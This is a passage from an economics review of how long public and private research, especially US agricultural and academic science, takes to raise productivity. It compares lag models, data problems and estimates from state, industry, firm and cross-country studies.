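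Series can also move together by chance. Many economic series behave like a random walk, in which each year's shock permanently changes the level. Such a series is said to have a unit root. Two unrelated random walks often move in the same direction for decades, and regressing one on the other then shows a close but meaningless relationship, called a spurious regression. One warning sign is errors that keep the same sign for years at a time. The Durbin-Watson statistic measures this and is near 2 when one year's error is unrelated to the next. Johnson, in *Rates of Return on New Zealand R&D*, found values between 0.20 and 0.80 in ten equations for the New Zealand economy and its sectors before adding research to them.

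Economists therefore test each series for a unit root. If productivity and the knowledge stock both have one, they test whether the two series are cointegrated, meaning that a combination such as ln A − β ln K has no unit root and keeps returning to a stable level. If the series are cointegrated, the regression estimate of β approaches its true value faster than usual as the sample grows. Thirtle and colleagues found cointegration in the British data, so the relationship they estimated between knowledge and productivity probably isn't a coincidence caused by both series drifting.

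Cointegration is much better evidence for the elasticity than for the lag. Suppose we build two stocks from the same series of logged spending, using two different sets of lag weights that each sum to one. The stocks then differ only by a combination of past yearly changes in logged spending. If those changes have no unit root, neither does the gap between the stocks. So if one stock is cointegrated with productivity, the other is too, with the same elasticity β. A cointegration test therefore cannot distinguish a lag that peaks in year 13 from one that peaks in year 24.

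### Research missing from the stock

Private companies have paid for about half of US agricultural research since the 1950s, but most keep their budgets confidential. Foreign research is also hard to count. Alston and Pardey (2001), in *Attribution and other problems in assessing the returns to agricultural R&D*, treat this as a problem of attributing each gain to the research that produced it. Because private and public spending tended to grow together, Andersen expects studies that leave out private research to overestimate the elasticity of public research.

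Leaving out private research can also bias the estimated lag. The economists Chavas and Cox found that private research has its strongest effect after 5 to 10 years and public research after 15 to 25, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's agriculture college. If an equation includes only public spending, the early weights will probably absorb some of the private effect, making public research appear to pay off sooner than it does.

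The opposite happened in Britain. Thirtle and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to public research alone, then added farm size and patents, which stood in for private research. This raised the early weights on public research, lowered the later ones, and increased its elasticity from 0.11 to 0.32. Thirtle and colleagues suggest that public and private research may make each other more productive. Leaving out private research can evidently bias both the elasticity and the lag, in a direction that is hard to predict.

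A lag that is too short leaves out the oldest public research spending. Because old and recent budgets are correlated, the estimates attribute the effect of the missing years to recent ones. Alston and colleagues conclude that this biases the weights at short lags upward, so research seems to pay off sooner than it does, and that it probably inflates the measured return too.

Research also crosses state borders, which is why Andersen adds a second set of weights for research done elsewhere. Adam Jaffe proposed a way to calculate them. List the shares of each state's research budget that go to each field, as vectors vᵢ and vⱼ, and set the weight to

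ωᵢⱼ = vᵢ·vⱼ / √[(vᵢ·vᵢ)(vⱼ·vⱼ)]

The weight is 1 when two states divide their research budgets in the same way and 0 when their budgets have nothing in common. If one state spends 80 percent on corn and 20 percent on dairy, and another does the reverse, the weight is 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47. This measures how similar the states' research is, which may differ from how much farmers in one state use the other's research. *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research* (Alston, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) found that spillovers between states are important and that a badly specified model can cause significant bias.

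Leaving out spillovers mainly biases the elasticity, because it credits a state's own research with gains from research done elsewhere. But the usual formula also applies the same lag to borrowed research as to local research. That lag is probably too short for borrowed research, since breeders may need years to adapt a variety to a new region, as they did with hybrid corn.

One could instead enter local and outside research as separate stocks, but these tend to be collinear. Johnson had a similar problem with private and public research in New Zealand. In manufacturing, the estimated elasticity for public research was −0.34 for 1962 to 1983 and 1.41 for 1984 to 1998, but −1.19 for the whole period, and all three numbers are hard to believe.

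### Budgets that respond to growth

The estimates so far assume that research affects productivity and not the other way round. But governments may spend more on farm research when farming does well, or when they expect it to. Griliches warned that a careless study could mostly measure the effect of output on research.

Pardey and Craig used Granger tests to check whether farm output and research spending help to predict each other. One series "Granger-causes" another if adding its past values improves on predictions made from the other's own past alone. This held in both directions for all six combinations of three output measures and two spending measures. Past output affected research budgets for up to about ten years. The evidence was weaker when they forecast the years 1971 to 1984 from earlier data only. Past research still improved forecasts of productivity but not of the other two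 output measures, and past output improved forecasts of research spending in only one of the six combinations. In Britain, Thirtle and colleagues found that research, patents and farm size all helped to predict productivity, with little sign of feedback to research.

Andersen thinks that lag models mostly avoid reverse causation, because a good harvest today cannot change a budget from ten years ago. That is true of unexpected growth, but not of growth that politicians anticipated. Suppose a legislature expects new export markets to expand farming and raises the research budget first. Spending then comes before growth without causing it, and a Granger test would still find that spending predicts growth. The estimated elasticity would be too high, and the estimated lag would also be wrong, because its weights would partly reflect how far ahead politicians look. To avoid this, economists need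 budget changes unrelated to expected growth, but long national series rarely contain many.

### What a good fit can establish

Comparing fits can rule out a lag that is far from the truth, as when Wang and colleagues rejected the geometric models on US farm data. It is much worse at choosing between plausible shapes. Thirtle and colleagues fitted quadratics, a trapezoid, a beta distribution (a flexible curve with one peak) and fourth-degree polynomials to the British data. They also tried a gamma curve, but the estimation did not converge. The elasticities ranged from 0.11 to 0.52, and the implied rates of return from 15 to 71 percent a year.

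One of the fourth-degree polynomials had two peaks, at 3 and 20 years, and no significant effect in years 11 to 17, where the weights in the other models were largest. It fitted nearly as well as the best single-peaked curve tried up to then. The two peaks might have been real, since British public research included both work close to the market and quite basic biology. But when Thirtle and colleagues changed how they modelled patents, the lag went back to a single peak and the fit improved. That change moved the estimated peak for public research by several years, and in the US data the choice between logarithms and levels moved it by 11 years.

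Estimating one lag from a long period also assumes that the lag stayed the same throughout. Pardey and Craig doubted this for the United States, where the states' share of public farm research funding rose from 20 percent in the 1890s to 55 percent by 1974–1983. Thirtle and colleagues point out that biotechnology may have shortened the lag while stricter regulation lengthened it. An estimate for the whole period averages over such changes and may not describe research that starts now.

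Andersen calls the econometric evidence on lag distributions "especially weak" and says that nobody has estimated one directly. This is slightly too strong, because Pardey and Craig estimated free-form weights, but those weights support a conclusion only about the length of the lag. The elasticity is better established. Andersen lists several studies of public agricultural research that estimate it at between 0.2 and 0.5, though they share many of the same problems with trends and missing research.

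Griliches expected the lag for basic research to be flatter and more variable than the lag for other research, which would make it even harder to detect. National data provide only one productivity series to explain, and spending on basic research looks much like any other series that rises over time. He thought it unrealistic to expect econometrics to uncover the effect of basic research on productivity without much better records of how industries use it. Agriculture was the only industry he named where the data could connect spending on basic research to the industry that used the research.

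## What agricultural research shows

The United States has publicly funded farm research for well over a century and has recorded what it spent. In 1889, soon after the Hatch Act set up federal funding for state experiment stations, federal and state governments appropriated $1.12 million. By 2006 they were spending $4.62 billion a year, an average increase of 3.8 percent a year after inflation. States have their own research budgets and farm statistics, so economists can compare the histories of 48 states. Crop varieties are also easy to date because breeders name them and government surveys count the acres planted with each one.

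Public funding also avoids double counting, because a farm's inputs don't include the payroll of the state experiment station. Alston and colleagues point out that a company's measured inputs may already include its research staff and equipment, so a study of companies can count that spending twice.

Yields alone suggest that the payoff was slow. US corn yields grew 0.01 percent a year from 1866 to 1935 and 3.01 percent a year from 1936 to 2005, so public research had been under way for more than four decades before yields began to rise quickly. But the early budgets were small, and some of the early work went into keeping yields from falling as pests evolved and farming moved to new land.

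Many economists nevertheless assumed short lags. Alston and colleagues tabulated 1,772 published estimates of the returns to agricultural research, and 49 percent of them used a lag of 20 years or less. Among the 790 with an explicit lag shape, 40 percent assumed no gestation lag. The earliest studies could hardly use longer lags, because their data covered too few years.

### The study of 48 states

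Alston, James and colleagues (2010), in *Research Lags and Spillovers*, had enough data to test longer lags. They measured productivity in each of the 48 contiguous states from 1949 to 2002, using 58 categories of inputs and 74 of outputs, and matched it with public spending on research and farm advice since 1890. This gave them 2,592 observations, while a national series for the same years would have 54. The extra observations add less information than one would expect from their number, because research budgets tended to rise together across states and the model gives every state the same lag.

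The equation for state i in year t is

ln Aᵢₜ = cᵢ + β₁ ln Sᵢₜ + β₂ ln Oᵢₜ + β₃ ln Zᵢₜ + uᵢₜ

S is the knowledge stock from the state's own research, and O is the stock from research by other states and the federal government. Z is an index of September pasture conditions, a proxy for the weather. The constant cᵢ accounts for lasting differences between states, such as soil.

The 64 gamma curves combine eight values of D with eight values of L, both ranging from 0.60 to 0.95. The earliest peak was in year 2, and some curves were still rising at the 50-year cut-off. The search therefore didn't test the geometric model, in which the effect peaks in year 0. In the best-fitting curve (D = 0.90, L = 0.70), the effect of research peaks 24 years after the spending. Half of the total effect has arrived by year 26 and three-quarters by year 32.

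When the same data are used in levels instead of logarithms, the best-fitting curve peaks in year 13, and half of the effect occurs by year 15. A logarithmic equation relates percentage growth in the stock to percentage growth in productivity, while a linear one relates absolute increases. Budgets and productivity both grew severalfold, so the same percentage change is a much larger absolute change late in the period than early on. The lag estimates from the two equations therefore depend partly on different years.

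The logarithmic and linear versions also differ in whether a state's own research has a larger effect than research from elsewhere. In the logarithmic version, the elasticity is 0.32 for a state's own research and 0.24 for research from elsewhere. In the linear version, the figures are 0.13 and 0.53.

Alston and colleagues preferred the logarithmic model because it performed better statistically and agreed better with what they already believed about research lags. It accounts for 88 percent of the variation in the logarithm of productivity, while the linear model accounts for 73 percent of the variation in productivity itself, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Their beliefs about lags came partly from the histories of crops and machines, so the year-24 peak isn't fully independent of those histories, which can't serve as a fresh test of the model.

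Yao and Andersen (2010), in *Agricultural R&D Lags from a Dual Perspective*, fitted the same 64 curves to a different measure of productivity. When farms become more productive, the prices of their products fall relative to the prices of their inputs, so the ratio of input prices to output prices can stand in for productivity. This ratio has a correlation of 0.98 with the usual measure. The best logarithmic curve peaked in year 30, and the six best peaked anywhere from year 24 to year 44, with nearly the same elasticities. Subsidies and export markets also affect farm prices, so the later peak may not be a better estimate. But the spread among the six best curves again shows that the timing of the peak has little effect on the fit.

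### The comparison with geometric models

Wang, Alston and Pardey tested the geometric model directly on national data. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (Alston and Pardey 2022) gives results from an early version of that study, which compared four gamma curves, Huffman and Evenson's trapezoid, two geometric models, and a model from growth theory in which research has its full effect at once and keeps it forever. In the table, a smaller squared error means a better fit. The gamma peaks follow from the formula, assuming no separate gestation period.

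| Lag model | Peak (years after spending) | Research elasticity | Sum of squared errors | Passed cointegration tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, D = 0.75, L = 0.80 | 12 | 0.307 | 0.074 | Yes |
| Gamma, D = 0.75, L = 0.85 | 17 | 0.304 | 0.083 | Yes |
| Gamma, D = 0.85, L = 0.80 | 24 | 0.247 | 0.096 | Yes |
| Gamma, D = 0.90, L = 0.70 | 24 | 0.235 | 0.098 | Yes |
| Trapezoid, 35 years | about 9 to 15 | 0.299 | 0.073 | No |
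| Geometric, 10 percent depreciation | at or near the start | 0.227 | 0.077 | No |
| Geometric, 15 percent depreciation | at or near the start | 0.205 | 0.078 | No |
| Immediate and permanent | none | −0.115 | 0.100 | No |

The immediate and permanent model fails clearly. It fits worst, and its elasticity is negative, which would mean that research makes farms less productive.

The case against the geometric model is weaker. The model fits almost as well as the best gamma curve and better than the gamma curve chosen in the 48-state study. The gamma stocks passed the cointegration tests and the geometric stocks failed them. But two stocks built from the same budgets should normally pass or fail together, so the split result may only show that the tests are unreliable on about 70 years of data. Alston and Pardey acknowledge that the statistics don't distinguish well between the models. The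 decisive evidence for them is what economists already know about how long farm research takes. That seems reasonable for agriculture, where the histories are detailed, but it means the productivity data alone did not rule out the geometric model.

The gamma curves fit steadily worse as their peaks move later. The preferred curve peaks in about year 12 and is almost identical to the trapezoid. In 2008, Alston, Pardey and Ruttan had said that the trapezoid probably was too short and peaked too early. The newer gamma result doesn't refute the older one, because the two come from different data and slightly different equations, but it makes the year-24 peak look like one reasonable estimate among several.

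Wang and colleagues also prefer a 50-year gamma lag in their published article, with a research elasticity of 0.21. The elasticity was 0.28 in their working paper and 0.31 in the 2022 version.

Fifty years is only the point at which these curves end. In the curve that peaks in year 12, about 21 percent of the total effect occurs in years 0 to 9, compared with 0.5 percent in the curve from the 48-state study. Anyone who quotes a 50-year lag should therefore say which curve they mean.

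### Other estimates

Huffman and Evenson's trapezoid-shaped lag also describes US public research. Thirtle and colleagues write that its weights rise for seven years, stay level for six and fall for 20. In a 35-year lag, that leaves about two years before the research has any effect. Alston and colleagues admit that it is hard to distinguish this shape from their own gamma curve by statistics alone.

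Chavas and Cox used a method that doesn't impose a particular lag shape, and found that the effect of private research peaked earlier than that of public research. According to Thirtle and colleagues, the effect of private research in that study rose early and then tailed off, while the effect of public research, which was more basic, built up slowly. This is some of the best evidence in agriculture that more basic research takes longer to pay off, although it compares private with public research and doesn't isolate basic research.

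Thirtle and colleagues estimated the lag from separate data for Britain. In their preferred model, public research has a significant effect from year 7 to year 21, and the curve is roughly symmetrical, so it peaks near year 14. Their budget data start in 1940, so they could not have detected effects after 40 or 50 years. They also cite a South African study that found a lag of no more than nine years. South Africa's research system mostly adapted existing technology to local conditions, which is quicker than starting from new science.

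Baldos and colleagues used Bayesian methods on US data for 1949 to 2011. In their preliminary results, the elasticity had a 95 percent chance of lying between 0.21 and 0.50 in the logarithmic model and between 0.08 and 0.37 in the linear one. The linear model started with a gamma curve that peaks in year 13, and fitting it to the data moved the average peak to year 18. The gap between the two models' peaks narrowed from 11 years to five.

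| Estimate | Research covered | Length of lag (years) | Peak (years after spending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 states, logarithmic | US public | 50 | 24 |
| 48 states, linear | US public | 50 | 13 |
| Yao and Andersen, prices, logarithmic | US public | 50 | 30 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 version | US public | 50 | about 12 |
| Baldos and colleagues, logarithmic | US public | 50 | 23 |
| Baldos and colleagues, linear | US public | 50 | 18 |
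| Huffman and Evenson | US public | 35 | about 9 to 15 |
| Chavas and Cox | US public | – | 15 to 25 |
| Chavas and Cox | US private | – | 5 to 10 |
| Thirtle and colleagues | UK public | significant in years 7 to 21 | about 14 |

The peaks for public research range from about year 10 to year 30. Most of the studies use much the same US history, and the first three rows share one set of state data, so the table contains less independent evidence than its number of rows suggests. The British study is the most independent, and its peak is in the earlier half of the range. The fairest summary seems to be a peak between 12 and 25 years, with little evidence for choosing any single year within that period.

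### Hybrid corn and wheat

Crop histories offer a rough check on these figures, though the answer depends on where one starts the clock. For hybrid corn, Alston and colleagues give a detailed timeline:

- **1908–1909:** George Shull, a geneticist at Cold Spring Harbor, reports experiments on inbreeding corn and describes how to make hybrid seed by crossing two inbred lines.
- **1917–1918:** Donald Jones develops the double cross, which combines four inbred lines. Inbred plants of the time were too weak for Shull's simpler method to be practical on a commercial scale.
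- **1922:** Iowa's experiment station starts an inbreeding programme.
- **1933:** Farmers plant the first widely adapted hybrid, Iowa 939.
- **1960s:** Breeders have improved the inbred lines so much that seed growers switch almost entirely to Shull's single cross.

The lag is shorter when it is measured from more applied research and over a smaller area. Iowa's programme took 11 years to produce a successful hybrid, and hybrids covered most of the state's corn by 1940, 18 years after the programme began. Hybrids reached 80 percent of US corn acreage about 32 years after Jones's double cross. Shull's method took about 50 years to become standard practice.

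The longer figures probably overstate the delay for an average research dollar. Lag weights start from the year the money is spent, and states were still spending on adapting hybrids to local conditions long after 1918. Hybrid corn is also a famous success, and no comparable timeline exists for the many lines of research that failed. Even so, the history fits a lag that peaks in its late teens or twenties better than one that peaks at year 12 or 13.

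Wheat has a broader record, covering 1,051 varieties that became commercially significant in the United States between 1900 and 2003. The average age of the varieties in farmers' fields, counted from release and weighted by acreage, was 33 years in the 1920s and 13 years in the 1960s. By 2019 it was 9.3 years, according to newer data in Alston and Pardey's article. Allowing for breeding time, Alston and colleagues conclude that the average lag from applied wheat research to its effect on yields may be 15 to 25 years.

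The falling age of varieties suggests that the lag has shortened. Adding 5 to 10 years of breeding to the average age gives a lag of roughly 38 to 43 years for the 1920s and 14 to 19 years for 2019. A single lag fitted to most of the twentieth century averages over that change and may be too long for wheat research today. But these estimates leave out the use of old varieties as parents of new ones. Norin 10, a short-stemmed Japanese wheat, reached the United States in the 1940s. Orville Vogel, a government scientist in Washington State, crossed it with a local variety, and breeders in Mexico used that cross to develop varieties such as Pitic 62, released in 1962. Farmers still grow descendants of such crosses.

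### What is special to farming

Some of the delay comes from biology. Wheat breeders could normally make only one cross per growing season. Norman Borlaug, who led the Mexican breeding work, grew two generations a year, one at sea level in Sonora and the other in the highlands near Toluca. This cut the time to develop a variety from about ten years to five. Half of the development lag was therefore spent waiting for plants to grow, which has no direct equivalent in software or mathematics.

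Farming is also spread over many climates and soils, so breeders had to adapt hybrid corn region by region. Millions of separate owners then had to decide whether to use the result (the United States had 6.4 million farms in 1920). A large company that invents a better process for its own factories can introduce it much faster.

Biology can also shorten the useful life of research. Rust fungi evolve, so breeders have to keep replacing wheat varieties just to maintain yields. A theorem or a measurement of a physical constant doesn't lose value in this way. The lags from agriculture may therefore overstate how long research in other fields takes to become useful and understate how long it stays useful.

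### Whether long lags hold in industry

Alston and Pardey's objection to the geometric model applies to nearly all studies of other industries. They cite a review of 128 studies of industrial research, with 1,464 estimates of the rate of return. Of these estimates, 97 percent used the geometric model, 64 percent assumed 15 percent depreciation, and 88 percent allowed no gestation lag. Griliches wrote in 1992 that such "more or less contemporaneous timing" was "just not possible".

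Some of the evidence on how long agricultural research takes to pay off comes from products that companies sold to farmers. Monsanto, a chemical and seed company, set up a molecular biology group in 1981. Its researchers put an insect-killing bacterial gene into tomato plants in 1987 and produced a corn line with the gene in 1992. The company began selling the seed in 1997, 16 years after it set up the group. Scientists had discovered the bacterium in 1901.

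Adoption can also be slow when the product isn't biological. Fewer than 5 percent of US farms had a tractor before 1920, and the share levelled off at almost 90 percent only in the early 1970s. Tractors improved enormously over those 50 years, so later research produced much of their benefit. The share of farms with electricity rose from 7 percent to over 90 percent in 30 years, but this depended on power lines as well as on farmers' decisions.

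These examples are convincing evidence that industrial models need a gestation lag, but weaker evidence that the lag should be 50 years, because they are all major technologies and most company research goes into modest improvements to existing products. Companies in the surveys reported that their research began to earn money after only about two years, and even in farming, Chavas and Cox found that private research peaks earlier than public research. In a 2020 calculation of the returns to innovation, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers suggested 6.5 years as a middle estimate of the delay across all types of research. A lag of about that length for industry, with a longer one for the basic science behind it, would fit most of this evidence.

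### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The choice of lag also affects a prominent claim that research itself is becoming less productive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb used the equation

growth rate of productivity = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that the effective number of US researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Productivity growth did not rise with it, so research productivity, measured as productivity growth per effective researcher, fell by a factor of 42. Alston and Pardey repeated the calculation with their own data and found a fall by a factor of 38. They accept that growth per researcher has fallen sharply, but they dispute that this shows ideas are harder to find.

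They mainly object that Bloom's equation compares this year's growth with this year's researchers and treats every gain as permanent. If knowledge goes out of date, some research is needed just to replace what is lost. Suppose a country spends the same amount every year and each dollar adds as much to the knowledge stock as it always did. Eventually, new knowledge only offsets the losses, and growth falls to zero. The equation would then put research productivity at zero, even though the scientists are as effective as before.

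Research lags may also explain why farm productivity growth slowed. Growth in public research spending slowed from the mid-1970s. Yao and Andersen report that farm productivity grew 2.0 percent a year from 1949 to 1990 and 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2002. This delay of 15 years or more roughly matches the lag estimates, so the slowdown could reflect earlier budgets rather than less capable scientists. However, Yao and Andersen's price-based measure shows no slowdown after 1990.

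Alston and Pardey also count new wheat varieties. Farmers adopted about four a year in the 1920s and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of wheat-breeding scientists has stayed near 200 since 1970, so each now produces far more varieties. But the number of varieties is a doubtful measure of ideas. Breeders have been able to get patent-like protection for new varieties since 1970, which gives them a reason to release more. Wheat yields have also kept rising by about the same absolute amount each year, so their percentage growth has slowed.

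The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. With a research elasticity of 0.3, productivity growth of 1.5 percent a year requires the knowledge stock to grow 5 percent a year. Even if the lag weights never change, research spending must then also grow 5 percent a year. It would double about every 14 years, and growth per research dollar would halve each time. The kind of model Alston and Pardey use therefore implies that steady growth requires ever more research, and they say they would have objected much less if the other paper had claimed only that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

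## What studies of academic science and industrial basic research show

Farm research is convenient for economists because one industry uses most of the results. But companies making drugs, paint or semiconductors may all use the findings of a university chemistry department. Economists who study basic research have therefore counted scientific papers instead of dollars, or compared companies and countries that do different amounts of research. Their lags range from zero, which is usually assumed, to about 30 years, which is estimated.

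### Counting papers instead of dollars

The main estimate comes from Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, who used data from 1949 to 1983 to compare productivity in US manufacturing industries with the academic science available to them. Adams and Sveikauskas (1993), in *Academic Science, Industrial R&D, and the Growth of Inputs*, explain how the science is measured. The major abstracting journals in each field provide yearly worldwide counts of papers, usually from early in the twentieth century until 1983. Adding up these counts, with some allowance for obsolescence, gives a stock of papers for each field.

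Industries draw on different sciences, so the stock for industry i in year t gives most weight to the fields in which the industry employs scientists:

K(i, t) = Σⱼ R(i, j, t − D) × N(j, t − L)

R is the number of scientists in field j the industry employed D years earlier. N is the stock of papers in that field L years earlier, and L is the relevant lag here.

Suppose an industry employs 80 chemists and 20 physicists, and the stocks of papers are 50 units in chemistry and 30 in physics. K is (80 × 50) + (20 × 30) = 4,600. If the chemistry stock grows 10 percent, K rises by 8.7 percent, while the same growth in physics raises it by 1.3 percent. K also doubles if the industry doubles its staff in both fields, even if no new papers appear.

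That last property is a weakness, since companies may hire chemists because they expect to grow. Adams and Sveikauskas used staff numbers from five years earlier, which reduces this problem of reverse causation without removing it. The problem is smaller for the world's output of papers, because one US industry's fortunes have little effect on it.

Science can also reach an industry through other industries, as when a chemical company's new material improves another industry's product. A second stock covers this route. It multiplies the papers absorbed by the rest of industry by how closely the scientists there match the industry's own scientists by field, using the formula Jaffe proposed for comparing research programmes.

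Adams found that academic science contributed substantially to productivity growth, with three different lags:

- About 10 years for academic technology.
- About 20 years for academic science that an industry absorbs itself.
- About 30 years for academic science that arrives through other industries.

These lags start when research appears in the academic community, while the agricultural lags start when the money is spent. A fair comparison would add the time needed to do and publish the research.

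### How firm the 20-year figure is

Adams and Sveikauskas chose their lags by trying several and keeping those with statistically significant effects. They found lags of 1 to 2 years for company R&D, 5 to 10 years for academic computer science and engineering, and 20 to 30 years for basic sciences such as physics and chemistry. This agrees well with the 1990 results, but it is only a partial check because both studies use the same paper counts, and the later one explains growth in labour and capital, not productivity.

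As with farm budgets, almost any lag fits equally well when the stock of papers grows steadily, so researchers have to estimate the timing from years when publishing sped up or slowed down and from differences between fields. A lag of "roughly 20 years" could therefore easily be 15 or 25.

Nearly 400 later works cite Adams, but there appears to be no published replication of the lag estimates since 2015. CitEc's *James Adams*, a list of recent citing works, includes a 2024 study of a related question, how basic, applied and experimental research contributed to productivity in China. The standard figure for academic science is therefore still based on papers published before 1984.

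### A long lag and fast depreciation

A 20-year lag seems hard to reconcile with rapid obsolescence. If a scientific paper lost 9 to 13 percent of its value each year, starting at publication, only 6 to 15 percent would remain when industry first used it 20 years later.

The formula avoids this because L moves the whole stock back in time. With L at 20, a paper counts for nothing until it is 20 years old. It then counts in full and starts to lose value:

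wₛ = 0 for s below 20, and
wₛ ∝ (1 − d)^(s − 20) for s of 20 or more.

This is the geometric model with a 20-year gestation lag added at the front. The peak lag is also 20 years, but the mean lag is 20 + (1 − d)/d, or 27 to 30 years at these depreciation rates. The depreciation rate measures how much less a 30-year-old paper contributes than a 20-year-old one, and doesn't apply to the first 20 years. It is therefore compatible with the gestation lag, although the jump from no effect to full effect is obviously too abrupt. Some papers are used within a few years, and many are never used.

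Adams concluded from the long lags that higher real interest rates should shift spending from basic research to development. If the rate rises from 3 to 6 percent, a benefit 20 years away loses 44 percent of its present value, compared with 6 percent for a benefit two years away.

### What happens in the meantime

Scientists usually hear about new results in much less than 20 years. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures diffusion by the most common lag, which averages three years both between universities and between firms and universities. The average lag can be much longer than the most common one because some papers keep gaining new readers for decades. Still, most of the delay before research pays off probably comes after companies' scientists could have read it.

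Adams and Sveikauskas model company R&D as a search for better methods. In simplified form, a company runs n projects, each with a chance p of beating its current best method. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten projects, that chance is 65 percent when p is 0.10 and 80 percent if new science raises p to 0.15. Each success sets a higher standard for later projects, so without new science p keeps falling and the company eventually stops doing research. In this model, science raises productivity only through the company's own R&D, so the lag between science and productivity includes the time that R&D takes.

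Companies that work directly with scientists still have to wait for the benefits. Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2019), in *Technological Learning and Innovation Gestation Lags at the Frontier of Science*, studied companies that received their first order from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, between 1995 and 2008. They compared companies that were already suppliers with those that had yet to become suppliers. Suppliers went on to file more patent applications, but the effect took five to eight years to appear. That lag doesn't include any further time between a patent application and sales. The lag for the physics itself is probably longer, because the suppliers were learning from building unusual equipment, not applying discoveries about particles.

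Other researchers have started with products and worked backwards. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, took a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries and looked at new products and processes that drew on academic research from the previous 15 years. Because of this cutoff, the survey could not measure longer lags. Some people, particularly in the drug industry, objected that academic research is often first used more than 15 years later. Mansfield acknowledged that leaving out older research tends to make the estimated return too low.

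### Basic research inside companies

Two economists found that companies' own basic research was associated with unusually high productivity. Mansfield (1980), in *Basic research and productivity increase in manufacturing*, used data on 20 industries for 1948 to 1966 and on 16 firms for 1960 to 1976. A dollar of basic research appeared to be worth about twice as much as a dollar of other R&D in the industry data and 16 times as much in the firm data. Sixteen firms is a very small sample, and the gap between the two ratios is a reason to distrust both.

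Griliches (1998), in *Productivity, R&D, and Basic Research at the Firm Level in the 1970s*, a paper first published in 1986, repeated the exercise with records on about 1,000 of the largest US manufacturers. On average they spent less than 3 percent of their R&D budgets on basic research. To measure the premium, Griliches let each dollar of basic research count as 1 + δ dollars of other research. If s is the share of basic research in the total R, effective research is

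R* = R(1 + δs)

and for small values of δs, α ln R* is roughly α ln R + αδs. A regression of productivity on both terms gives α and αδ, and dividing the second coefficient by the first gives δ. In one regression for 1972 the coefficients were 0.126 and 0.499, so δ was about 4 and a dollar of basic research counted as much as five other dollars. Across the main regressions δ ranged from 2.5 to 4.5. Similar regressions on profits implied values of 30 to 60, and Griliches thought the underlying coefficients were possibly too large to be credible.

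Successful companies may be able to afford more basic research. Griliches therefore also looked at productivity growth from 1966 to 1977, which removes any permanent advantage a company has. An increase in the share of basic research from 2.6 to 9.7 percent was associated with productivity growing about 0.4 percentage points a year faster. Assuming this faster growth lasts forever, Griliches calculated a premium of about 7 to 1, or 3.2 to 1 after allowing for different trends in each industry. A run of good luck could still raise both growth and research spending, and Griliches called the results only prima facie evidence.

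Neither study provides much evidence about lags. Griliches built the R&D stock with 15 percent depreciation and no gestation lag. His regressions compared the share of basic research with productivity in the same year or five years later, and his growth regressions used the share in 1972, halfway through the period. He also estimated an equation close to Mansfield's, which relates growth to R&D as a share of sales. It implied a premium of about 5 to 1, but it also assumed that research is useful immediately.

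A premium found this way could still come from old research. Companies that did a lot of basic research in 1972 had probably done a lot in the 1950s, and the regression would credit the later spending with the earlier results. The premium could also arise because basic research helps a company use other people's science. *The Contribution of Science and Technology to Production* (Adams, 2005) summarises earlier research in which companies spent more on learning from universities when there was more university research to learn from. A company could profit quickly from employing a chemist who recognises the value of a 20-year-old academic paper, even though the science took decades to pay off.

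### Comparing countries

If science benefits many industries, a whole country's productivity should reflect more of the gains than one company's does. In *Estimating the Returns to Public R&D Investments*, van Elk, ter Weel and colleagues (2019) estimated returns at the country level, using data on 22 developed countries from 1963 to 2011. They counted all R&D done outside private companies as public, including work at universities and government laboratories. Their main models use an R&D stock with 15 percent depreciation and a one-year lag, and they also tried lags of two and ten years.

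The table gives the estimated research elasticity of public R&D. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

| Model | Outcome | One-year lag | Ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas | GDP | 0.006 | −0.003 |
| Cobb-Douglas | TFP | 0.032 | −0.013 |
| Error correction | GDP | −0.126* | −0.038 |
| Error correction | TFP | −0.287* | −0.067 |
| Translog | GDP | −0.159* | −0.257* |
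| Augmented | TFP | 0.039* | 0.042* |

The error-correction model separates short-run changes from the long-run relationship. The translog model lets the effect of each input depend on the others. The augmented model adds public infrastructure, foreign investment and high-technology trade, and lets the return to research vary with national conditions.

The negative estimates are hard to take literally, because an elasticity of −0.159 would mean that doubling a country's public research stock lowers GDP by about 10 percent. The positive estimate is also fragile. Without the terms that let returns vary between countries, the elasticity in the augmented model was −0.009 and statistically insignificant. Estimates for individual countries ranged from −0.02 in the United States to 0.14 in Ireland.

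These models could easily miss slow benefits. The Cobb-Douglas versions compare yearly growth rates, with a separate trend for each country and a separate constant for each year. The country trend absorbs any steady contribution from science, and the year constant absorbs the effect of a discovery that helps all 22 countries at once. The models therefore test only whether unusual growth follows an unusual rise in the research stock, one year later in the main version. A ten-year lag is a fairer test, and the simple models still gave poor results with it, but van Elk and colleagues did not try 20 or 30 years. The stocks of public and private research also have a correlation of 0.95, which makes their effects hard to separate.

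Earlier cross-country studies disagree in much the same way, according to the review by van Elk and colleagues. Guellec and Van Pottelsberghe estimated an elasticity of 0.17 for 16 countries. Khan and Luintel could not reproduce that result with newer data and a slightly different set of countries, and obtained a positive elasticity, averaging 0.21, only after adding more variables. Bassanini and co-authors found a negative effect in 15 countries, while Coe and co-authors found no robust effect in 24. In a British study with only 17 observations, Haskel and Wallis found that spending through the research councils was associated with higher productivity growth, but public R&D as a whole was not.

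This is weak evidence that public science has no economic return, and better evidence that researchers cannot estimate the return or its timing from a national productivity series without budget changes unrelated to expected growth.

### Why agriculture gives steadier answers

Agricultural studies mostly find that public research raises productivity, though their estimates of when the effect peaks differ by ten years or more. Studies of basic research have reached conflicting results on whether it raises productivity at all.

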